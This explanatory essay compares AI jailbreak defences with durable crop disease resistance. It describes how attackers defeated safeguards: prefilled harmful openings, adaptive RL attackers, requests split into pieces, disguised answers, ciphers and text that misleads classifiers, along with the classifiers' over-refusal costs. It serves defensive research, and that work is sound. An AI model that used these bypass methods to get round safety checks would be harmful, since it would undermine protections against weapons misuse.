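A jailbreak often disguises a request that the model would refuse. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tried to make models process the disguised request as if it were the plain one. They trained five models on about 100 pairs of prompts, each a forbidden request and a jailbreak version of it. Every prompt ends with the same few markers, which separate the user's turn from the model's. At those markers, training pushed the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally, towards the values that the plain request had produced in the original model.

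They compared this with an older method that used the same pairs but trained the model to answer the disguised request as it would have answered the plain one. The table calls the newer method activation training and the older one answer training.

Shah and colleagues tested both against fixed jailbreaks for new requests, then trained a fresh attacker against each defended model. This attacker was a language model that learned by reinforcement learning and could make 40 attempts at each request. The adaptive columns count a request as broken if any of the 40 attempts worked:

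| Model | No defence, fixed | No defence, adaptive | Activation training, fixed | Activation training, adaptive | Answer training, fixed | Answer training, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% | 4.5% | 1% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 0% | 18.4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 100% | 2.4% | 14% | 51.0% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 88% | 11.2% | 33% | 14.3% | 57% |
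| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.0% | 15% |

On three of the five models, an adaptive attacker that had succeeded on nearly every request succeeded on at most 1% after activation training on a small fixed set of examples. This shows that training on a fixed set can protect against adaptive attackers.

The table's low figures for activation training may partly reflect the adaptive attacker's limitations. On Qwen3-1.7B with answer training, fixed jailbreaks worked on 51% of requests, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on only 36%, even with 40 attempts per request. It could have done better by copying the fixed prompts, so it did not find the strongest attacks available.

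Circuit Breakers, which failed completely against Nasr and colleagues' attacker, also works by changing a model's activations. It pushes harmful requests towards a new internal state, whereas activation training pulls disguised requests towards a state in which the model already refuses. That difference might explain why activation training resisted attack and Circuit Breakers didn't, but so might the difference in attackers. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs 32 sessions of five attempts for each request instead of eight, and it could use the model's numerical scores. These two studies don't show how well activation training would resist the stronger attacker.

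Activation training did much worse against prompt injection. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections succeeded less than 3% of the time on each of three benchmarks, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts succeeded on 59% of the test examples. Across the five models, the adaptive attacker's success rate ranged from 37% to 96%.

One possible reason is that the model has already learned to refuse requests for weapons, including the kind that a jailbreak disguises. The injected instruction in these tests only told the model to begin its answer with a certain word. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the model has to work out who wrote it, and may have no existing response for the training to build on. The injection attacker also practised on about 19,000 attempts, compared with about 1,800 for the jailbreak attacker. With as much practice, the jailbreak attacker might have narrowed the gap.

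Shah and colleagues found signs that the jailbreak defence affects more than the wording of a refusal. The models they tested write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text stating a decision to comply, models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models with answer training complied.

The defence seems to depend largely on one shift in the activations. On Qwen3-8B, adding that shift to the undefended model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model removed most of the protection. A user who can only type prompts can't subtract it directly, but someone with a copy of the model could. Activation training also lowered each model's score on a general knowledge exam by 3–8 percentage points, compared with at most about 2 for answer training.

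### A Go program that kept losing

In the examples so far, the attacks used in training stayed the same while the model changed. The game of Go provides a good early test of training against an attacker that keeps adapting. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Yet by December 2022 Wang and colleagues had trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat that opponent. The opponent got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group. KataGo didn't detect that the ring was in danger, and the opponent captured it.

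*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines attempts to fix this. Go ought to be an easy case because the program is extremely capable, its opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and playing safely doesn't conflict with playing well. The attack space in the formula is known exactly, since it consists of every way of playing a legal game.

From that December, KataGo's developer tried to fix the flaw by starting a small fraction of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the ring trap. The resulting version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that attacker against the repaired program, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The extra training took 8% as much computing as the defence had used, and the new attacker won with a slight variation on the old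 trick.

They also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking stones back. An attacker using it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, although it did less well when KataGo spent longer on each move. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, again using the ring, which beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games. In those games KataGo searched 65,536 times before every move, although it plays at a superhuman level with only 64.

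Next they tried nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the program until it could beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker until it could win again or had used up its computing budget. The final program beat all eight earlier attackers almost every time, like a barley variety that resists every mildew race in the collection. But the ninth attacker, trained against this final version, won 42% of games even at 65,536 searches per move.

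They also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, and it won 81% of games when the program ran 512 searches per move. At 4,096 searches it won only 4%, while the original attacker had won 97% at that level against the original KataGo. So nine rounds of training made the program harder to beat, but mostly when it ran many searches per move. When it ran fewer, the new attacker learned to win sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unprotected program.

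The ninth attacker may have done better than the newcomer because it had learned from all the earlier versions, or because it trained for longer. The first explanation would matter to AI companies, because attackers can practise on each version of a public model as it comes out.

Nine rounds of training seem to have taught the program particular shapes, but not the general idea that a ring can be captured. Almost every attack that worked reliably was another form of the ring trap, differing in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A human player would hardly notice these differences and would find every form equally easy to avoid. The training also explored only a small part of the attack space, because each round added just one new attacker, developed from the previous one.

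Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and a modified attacker beat it in 78% of games, so the weakness was not due to the type of network. They suspect it arises because these programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which have the same blind spot.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to withstand them. A defender can therefore deal with a known attack using relatively little computing, but needs many more attacks to learn from. Tseng and colleagues suggested finding them with faster methods or training against a population of opponents.

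### Attackers and guards that evolve together

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a population of attackers and defenders. It mainly studied software security, with attackers that hide flaws in code and reviewers that look for them, but it also applied the same method to jailbreaks. Four attackers rewrote forbidden requests, and four guards decided which prompts to block before they reached a separate target model. An attacker earned a reward only if the target gave a harmful answer, and earned more if the guards had been inclined to let the prompt through. The guards also trained on harmless requests that looked suspicious, so that they could not score well by blocking everything.

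Every 50 rounds, the method removed the weakest attacker or guard and replaced it with a randomly altered version of a successful one or a mixture of two. The score that determined survival included how much each attacker or guard differed from its peers, which made the population less likely to settle on a single strategy. Raj and Deb (2026) propose a similar scheme in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* but do not test it. They argue that a defender trained against a single best-known attack can overfit to it.

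Pahwa and colleagues then tested a single guard from the final population on 1,725 prompts. The guard reduced the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer from 36.0% to 4.6%. About half of the prompts were harmless, so the rates among the harmful ones were roughly twice as high. On a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, the guard raised refusals modestly, from 2.1% to 3.8%.

Most of that improvement came from training on a fixed collection of examples. A guard trained only that way cut the figure from 36.0% to 9.2%, and evolution then halved it to 4.6%. The 1,725 prompts came from a published collection and didn't adapt to any of the guards, so the 4.6% is a result on a static attack set.

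A more demanding test used the final attacker from the training. Its own prompts got past different guards at these rates:

| Guard | Share of the attacker's prompts that worked |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, a published guard that took no part in the training | 27.8% |
| Guard trained against an attacker that never changed | 18.6% |
| Guard that evolved with the attackers | 9.3% |

The attacker had clearly learned something general, because its success rate against WildGuard more than doubled during training. The evolved guard resisted it best and still resisted older tactics, since attackers from earlier in the training did even worse against it. But this guard had faced that line of attackers throughout its training. KataGo also did well against the attackers from its own training, but lost to new ones trained against the finished program. Training a new attacker against the finished guard would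 be a much better test of how the guard might perform in use.

The range of attacks was also limited. Each attacker could write only one prompt at a time, so the guards were never trained against an attack spread over a conversation. The attackers were rewarded only when an automated judge rated an answer harmful, so a whole class of attacks could have gone unexplored because the judge missed the harm.

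### Which training carries over?

Comparisons between studies can mislead because the models and attackers differ. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single study that change one thing at a time.

How a model learns to respond to an attack appears to matter a great deal. Activation training and answer training used identical prompts, yet on Qwen3-8B the adaptive attacker broke 0% of requests after activation training and 30% after answer training. The AttentionSwitch experiment without jailbreaks in its training also supports this. Activation training and AttentionSwitch both seem to work by strengthening or extending the model's existing response to harmful content, rather than mainly by recognising known disguises. Similarly, *mlo* resistance in crops has lasted for decades in farmers' fields without detecting any particular fungal molecule. The parallel may not hold, because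 these defences have had only a few weeks or months of laboratory tests on fairly small models.

Training against an attacker that keeps changing also helps. Pahwa and colleagues' evolved guard let through half as many of the final attacker's prompts as the guard trained against an unchanging attacker. Some of that advantage comes from familiarity, since only the evolved guard had trained against earlier versions of that attacker. Their software experiments provide a cleaner comparison, because the reviewers faced code from four applications they had never seen. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, reviewers trained against a changing attacker scored 64.8%, a small but real gain over the 60.8% scored by reviewers trained against an unchanging one.

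Variety among the attackers also seems to help. When one attacker and one guard evolved together, 8.2% of the published prompts led to a harmful answer, compared with 5.9% for a population trained in an otherwise similar way. In the software experiments, removing the pressure to be different lowered the reviewers' score by 1.2 points and left the attackers using fewer strategies. In KataGo's nine rounds, the attacker changed but there was little variety, and the program kept losing to new forms of the same trick.

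A good score on known attacks is a poor guide to how well a model will resist new ones. In Shah and colleagues' prompt injection tests of GPT-OSS-20B, fixed injections on one benchmark succeeded 28% of the time after answer training and 39% after activation training, so a developer would naturally have chosen answer training. But adaptive attackers on the same benchmark succeeded on 57% of examples after answer training and 37% after activation training.

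## Which defences are costly to escape?

The defences that transferred best to new attacks seemed to work by strengthening the model's response to harmful content, however the prompt disguised it. This might help for one reason seen with the rice gene *Xa7*, which bacteria could at first escape only by damaging a protein that helped them infect rice. Someone who rewords a prompt to get past a patch gives up nothing, because they are still asking for the same thing. A defence aimed at the harmful answer itself should be harder on attackers, because they may have to make the answer vaguer or less accurate to hide it.

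This sacrifice is the cost of escape, which is separate from the effort of finding a way past the defence. Once someone has found a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating that effort, but any loss of quality recurs with each use.

### Refusals that rest on a few words

Ordinary refusal training can be very easy to escape. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta had trained to refuse, and it opened with one of two stock phrases 96% of the time.

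Before its safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When its answer was made to begin with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. People who begin by refusing rarely go on to help, and a model learns this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore succeed by teaching the model to open with a refusal.

Standard training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. Human trainers don't normally write examples in which someone starts giving harmful instructions and then stops. A model that reliably opens with a refusal also rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

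An attacker then only has to change the opening of the model's answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2 gave harmful content 42% of the time. The model's later token choices barely differed from those of the version without safety training, so the attack probably reduces the quality of the answer very little.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They tested it on the same 330 requests:

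| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string of text (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for how the model picks tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Some of the protection carried over to the last two attacks, which the new examples didn't include. The model became only slightly less helpful. But someone able to retrain it on harmful examples could still undo its refusals.

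Later researchers have looked for safety signals beyond the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations still differ between harmful and harmless answers well into the answer. The signal is weak in the answer's own tokens, but it becomes clear if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. It also gets clearer as the answer gets longer, which is bad for an attacker who wants a lot of detail.

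*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its method keeps the decision near the start of the response but replaces the stock refusal with a written assessment of the request and an explicit choice about whether to help. Attackers might try to forge that choice, but this doesn't always work. Shah and colleagues' activation-trained models usually refused even after someone had replaced their reasoning with a decision to comply. Yet in May 2026 DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied almost every time its answer was prefilled, so at least one major developer had not fixed the original weakness.

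### Reading the answer

A filter outside the model doesn't depend on how the answer begins. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic designed to stop universal jailbreaks from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff first write a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes many requests and answers to illustrate the rules. Anthropic translates and paraphrases this synthetic data, and rewrites some of it in the style of known jailbreaks.

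One trained classifier scores requests and another scores answers. The second updates its score after every token and stops the answer if the score gets too high. Staff can extend the system to a new danger by editing the rules and generating more data, without waiting for an attack.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, and they probably spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

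The most successful attackers either reworded questions until they looked harmless or got the model to write at great length. Sharma and colleagues think that many of the resulting answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. If so, evading the defence often left these attackers with less useful answers. However, this is Anthropic's judgement of its own system.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the parts of the system on a sample of prompts from the contest. With only the model's own safety training, 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the request classifier gave most of the benefit, cutting this to 2%. Then adding the answer classifier stopped three quarters of the remaining attacks, which brought the rate down to 0.5%.

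The prototype was too strict for real use, as it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Adding an improved version raised the model's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and its running cost by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of a large set of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The set was static, although it included disguises that the classifiers had not seen in training.

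For a week in February 2025, anybody could try to break a model protected by these classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The task was easier than it would normally be, because Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week and an automated grader showed participants when an answer was detailed enough.

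Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of attack that still beat this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In one, the attacker hides a request in pieces and has the model put it back together. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that the answer makes sense only alongside the request. The answer classifier never saw the request, so it could miss a disguised answer.

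Anthropic's successor system uses a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Running it on everything would be expensive, so a very cheap check of the model's internal activations screens all traffic first and passes on about 5.5%. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Serious breaches | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
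| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same, after a smaller classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| The same, after a check of activations | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

An attack counted as a serious breach if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design without finding a universal jailbreak.

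These counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious breaches, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 attempts, while the old rate would have produced about 19. That difference is less likely to be luck, but the testers' questions and rewards also changed. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

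### The jailbreak tax

The attacks that beat the original classifiers also made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on harmless graduate-level science questions, where guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this loss its name. It is hard to measure on harmful requests because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless biology and maths questions, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. In another test, they rewrote maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safeguards would make it refuse them. They kept only problems that the model could solve in an equally odd but harmless version,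 about subjects such as unicorns.

They calculated the tax as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so the many refusals a weak attack meets don't count as a loss of accuracy.

The tax varied widely between methods. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems. Under PAIR, the attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, the tax was about 91%, so the model solved only about 8%. PAIR may have garbled some of the questions as it rewrote them. Retraining the model, or filling the prompt with examples of answered questions, reduced accuracy very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a similar attack got answers over 99% of the time, and the largest tax was 26%.

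Attacks that worked often did not carry a higher or lower jailbreak tax than attacks that worked rarely, and larger Llama models lost about as much performance as smaller ones. A high tax on one method therefore does little to protect a model unless the defence also blocks the low-tax methods attackers could switch to.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic later found, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), that jailbreaks reduced accuracy less in stronger models. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored a Sonnet 4.5 that had not been jailbroken on all five sets of questions.

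Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test ciphers, which may be why they saw no benefit from a larger model. So a developer who improves a model can unintentionally make an old jailbreak more useful.

Most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the average says little about the attacks that do. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 25 harmful biology requests on three protected models. These were the most successful types:

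| Type of jailbreak | Share of requests that got past the classifier | Loss of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for misleading text | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Prompt injection | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex cipher | 52–92% | About a third |

The cipher fits the idea of a costly escape well, but the automated search does not. AISI announced the search attack in February 2026, the month after Anthropic described its successor system. The search finds text that misleads the classifier, but Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model can ignore this text and answer as usual. The versions that misled the classifier most did not damage the answers any more than the others did.

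Anthropic had aimed its classifiers at something attackers need, but these attackers got it anyway. The blackleg fungus escapes *Rlm4* in oilseed rape in a similar way. A small mutation keeps the plant from detecting a protein that is useful to the fungus. A classifier that checks answers is still a detector, so an attacker who can mislead it can keep the answer useful.

The attacker still has to search for a jailbreak, and the search presumably triggers the classifier many times, which gives the company a chance to notice the account and close it. But anyone who later receives the finished jailbreak avoids most of this effort and risk.

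A small drop in accuracy might still matter for long projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes all ten about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces its accuracy on each step by 7.7%, that falls to about 27%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't spot and fix mistakes. The second assumption is more plausible for a novice than for an expert.

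Zhu and colleagues found some evidence that jailbreaks reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across all the models, performance fell by an average of 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6. They still advise developers not to assume any loss of quality when arguing that a model is safe to release.

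### Leaving the knowledge out

Barley with *mlo* lacks a working protein that the mildew fungus uses to enter the leaf, so it doesn't need to detect the fungus to resist it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that never learned the dangerous information. A jailbreak may get such a model to comply, but the model can give little useful help.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test this. They listed terms from papers on biology that could be relevant to weapons, then searched the training text for documents containing at least two of them. Their strict filter removed every such document, or 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the text for a final stage. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage, so it removed only about 5% of that text. The milder filtering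 took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the risky biology, but did about as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on the unfiltered data. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps had usually been enough to undo earlier safeguards.

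That much retraining takes only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, so computing power wouldn't stop a serious attacker. Suitable text might be harder to get. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to create, and the collection contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

The protection failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers and gave the models each paper's abstract. The filtered models did well, as did the ordinary model. Adding Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful requests, made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

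A mildew spore can't supply the protein that *mlo* barley lacks, but a person can paste a missing document into a prompt. They have to find the right document first, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information with a search tool may gain little from the model. The defence is therefore easy to escape when the facts are easy to look up, and much harder to escape when they are obscure or scattered. A capable model might still help an attacker combine and apply what they found, but we can't tell how much from these small models.

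Filtering also works against only some kinds of harm. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Filtering would probably do little to prevent the behaviour in Amazon's report on Fable 5, since a model can learn to find software flaws from ordinary programming material.

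O'Brien and colleagues used small models that they had not trained to follow instructions, and measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Nobody has yet tested filtering for as long as farmers have grown *mlo* barley, or against people with a strong reason to defeat it.

### The price of breadth

Early *mlo* barley yielded less grain, and a broad AI defence can make a model less useful for ordinary work. The classifiers' refusal rates suggest that developers can quickly reduce this loss of usefulness. The prototype would have refused about 440,000 requests per million. The successor would have refused about 500 per million in December 2025, when Anthropic ran it on real traffic without letting it block any requests.

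The better design explains only part of that drop, because Anthropic had made the prototype deliberately strict. Anthropic says the successor cut refusals by 87%, comparing its 0.05% with the improved version's 0.38%. But that 0.38% was a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of requests. By that comparison, the successor reduced refusals by about a third.

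A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for a few people. If one request in a hundred were about biology, and all the refusals were of those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that one biology request in 20 was refused. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the check of activations, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did. Even a narrow patch can burden one group, as Anthropic's June 2026 classifier did with programmers.

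Companies can relax a classifier for customers they trust, such as a vaccine laboratory, but they can't switch on knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a separate database of the missing material, which the model could read when needed. This would work because a model can use documents it wasn't trained on, which is also why the filter fails against an attacker who already has them.

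## Do stacked or varied defences last longer?

A classifier can miss a disguised answer, and a model that never learned dangerous facts can still read them in a prompt. Developers therefore tend to use several defences at once. Breeders have the same option, and they can also spread different resistance genes over different plants, fields or years. *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes*, a review by a group of French researchers called the REX Consortium, sorts these options into four strategies. Each has a rough equivalent in AI:

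| Strategy | In crops | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramiding | Several genes in the same plant | Several safeguards around the same model |
| Mixing | Different genes in different plants or fields | Different models or safeguards for different users |
| Rotation | Genes take turns at the same site | Safeguards change on a schedule |
| Sequential release | One gene until it fails, then the next | A new patch after each jailbreak |

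Some plant pathologists call sequential release "plug, plant, pray". The consortium expects genes to fail soonest under this strategy and last longest under pyramiding, with the other two in between. It bases this ranking mainly on studies of pesticides, because few researchers have compared the strategies in crops.

### Gene pyramids

The case for a pyramid is mostly arithmetic. If one spore in a million can overcome gene A, one in a million can overcome gene B, and the two changes are independent, then only one spore in a million million can overcome both. A population of a billion spores would contain about a thousand that can overcome each gene, but would produce one that can overcome both only about once in a thousand generations.

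This changes if some farmers grow a variety with gene A alone. Spores that overcome A multiply there until they make up, say, half the population, or 500 million spores. About one in a million of these also overcomes B, so the fungus produces about 500 double mutants in every generation. A breeder who builds a pyramid therefore depends on competitors not releasing the same genes in separate varieties.

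Mating can also combine the two changes. If a strain that overcomes A mates with one that overcomes B, about a quarter of their offspring may inherit both abilities, assuming the fungus carries one copy of each gene and the genes lie far apart.

The genes also have to work in different ways. Two resistance genes in oilseed rape detect the same blackleg protein, AvrLm1, so a fungus that loses the protein can escape both, and putting both genes in one plant would add little protection.

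The consortium found many studies in which a pyramid outlasted a single gene. This is weak evidence for pyramids, because they use up more genes. If two genes would each last five years alone, a breeder could get ten years by releasing one after the other, so a pyramid of both has to last more than ten years to be worthwhile. Very few studies test whether a pyramid outlasts the same genes released in sequence.

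One three-year experiment compared a pyramid (several resistance genes in one plant) with mixtures and rotations, using root-knot nematodes, tiny worms that attack the roots of pepper and lettuce. The resistance genes lasted longer in the pyramid. But in a mathematical model, the pathogen evolved the same way whether two genes were in one plant or in a random mixture of single-gene plants. Several wheat varieties in western Europe have resisted yellow rust for more than 15 years, and geneticists later found combinations of resistance genes in them. This is encouraging, though researchers chose to study those varieties because they had lasted.

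A pyramid can also make failure more damaging. A strain that overcomes it defeats several genes at once, and breeders may have no others ready. The consortium points out that risk is the chance of failure multiplied by the damage, so making failure rarer doesn't always reduce it.

### A major gene in a partly resistant plant

Breeders can also add a major gene to a plant that already has quantitative resistance. Two French experiments tested whether this keeps the gene effective for longer.

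In *Quantitative resistance increases the durability of qualitative resistance to Leptosphaeria maculans*, Brun, Besnard and colleagues (2010) put *Rlm6*, a major gene for resistance to blackleg, into two varieties of oilseed rape. Eurol is susceptible, while Darmor has quantitative resistance that protects the stems of adult plants but not their leaves. After each harvest, they collected infected stem bases from each type of plant, with and without *Rlm6*, and used them to infect a separate series of fields the following year. Each population of the fungus therefore spent several years adapting to one type of plant.

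In the susceptible variety, *Rlm6* had stopped working by the third season. In the partly resistant variety it still worked after five years.

This was a hard test, because about a sixth of the fungus samples from the first autumn could already overcome *Rlm6*. An earlier account of the experiment, *Quantitative resistance associated with a very efficient major gene*, reports that strains that couldn't overcome *Rlm6* soon disappeared from the samples taken from *Rlm6* plants with and without quantitative resistance. So virulent strains replaced the others despite the quantitative resistance, which seems to have worked by keeping their numbers very low. In two of the years, the researchers could collect only nine and seven fungus samples from the plants with both kinds of resistance.

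The fungus eventually overcame *Rlm6*. *Quantitative resistance affects the speed of frequency increase but not the diversity* reports that when the experiment was continued, the gene lost its effect in the partly resistant variety too, five years later than in the susceptible one. Even then, the partly resistant plants had little disease. The fungus had overcome the gene through similar genetic changes in both varieties, so the plant's other resistance had slowed the process without preventing those changes.

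Palloix, Ayme and Moury (2009), in *Durability of plant major resistance genes to pathogens depends on the genetic*, background, studied potato virus Y in pepper. They infected young plants by hand with a strain that the resistance gene *pvr2³* normally stops:

| Plants | Inoculated | Infected |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance gene | 332 | 332 |
| *pvr2³* in a susceptible plant | 332 | 76 |
| *pvr2³* in a partly resistant plant | 471 | 0 |

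If *pvr2³* had failed as often in the partly resistant plants as in the susceptible ones, about 108 of the 471 would have caught the virus. The two types of plant differed in many genes, so the experiment doesn't show which genes protected *pvr2³*.

The virus needed only one small mutation to overcome *pvr2³* in a susceptible plant. Palloix and colleagues tested five such mutants on the partly resistant plants, and three infected at least 60% of the plants at the first attempt. These mutants could presumably have arisen in some of the 471 plants, but the virus multiplied so slowly there that they never took over.

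The researchers then ran a test closer to farming, with 100 plants carrying both kinds of resistance in each of two plastic tunnels. Aphids spread the original virus and one of the mutants. After 18 weeks, only four of the 200 plants had caught the virus, and in all four the mutant had gained at least one more mutation. The researchers started a second season with virus from one of those four plants, and it infected 75% of the resistant plants in one tunnel and 87% in the other.

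The combined resistance therefore failed within two seasons once the virus had a head start. The researchers gave the virus that head start in the experiment, and farmers would do the same by growing peppers with *pvr2³* and no other resistance. Palloix and colleagues advise breeders to select for the gene and a suitable genetic background together, instead of adding the gene to susceptible varieties first.

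A major gene may also protect quantitative resistance. European farmers grew the oilseed rape variety Jet Neuf almost exclusively from 1977 to 1983, and its resistance did not erode. Breeders usually credit its quantitative resistance, but Brun and colleagues note that it also carries the major gene *Rlm4*. That gene may have stopped enough of the fungus to keep the rest from adapting to the quantitative resistance.

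### What a strong gene can hide

While a major resistance gene works, breeders can't see which plants also have the partial resistance that would protect that gene, so they end up selecting for yield and quality instead. If a breeder crosses a wheat line that has ten minor resistance genes with a line that has none, the resulting lines inherit five on average. A breeder who could see disease might keep the lines with seven or eight, but one who can't will end up with about five. After two more crosses with lines that have none, the average falls to just over one.

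J. E. Van der Plank, who introduced the terms vertical and horizontal resistance, described this loss in 1963 and named it the Vertifolia effect, after a potato variety with strong major genes against late blight. When the blight pathogen overcame those genes, Vertifolia suffered more than varieties that relied on them less.

Researchers now use the name for two different claims. *Toward combining qualitative race-specific and quantitative race-nonspecific disease resistance by genomic selection* uses it to mean that when a major gene fails, large differences appear between varieties that had all looked fully resistant. The failure of *Yr15* is good evidence for that. According to AHDB, the gene may have been in about a third of Britain's recommended wheat varieties.

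Van der Plank's own claim, that breeding under a strong gene erodes a variety's other resistance, is harder to prove. A variety that does badly after its major gene fails may have had parents with little other resistance. The *Yr15* ratings show how much resistance each variety had left in 2025, but not how much its ancestors had. They also show that the loss isn't inevitable, since some varieties with *Yr15* still had other effective genes. Plant pathologists have reported other cases without the effect. A better test would be to breed two sets of lines from the same cross, one with the major gene and one without, then expose both to a strain that overcomes that gene.

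This hiding is a practical problem even if no resistance has eroded. Burdon, Barrett and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding deployment of resistance in cereals using evolutionary principles*, explain that one major gene can also hide the effect of another. To tell them apart, a breeder needs samples of the pathogen that overcome one gene and not the other. Such samples were hard to find for *Yr15*, because the gene had worked against genetically diverse strains from a worldwide collection of more than 3,000.

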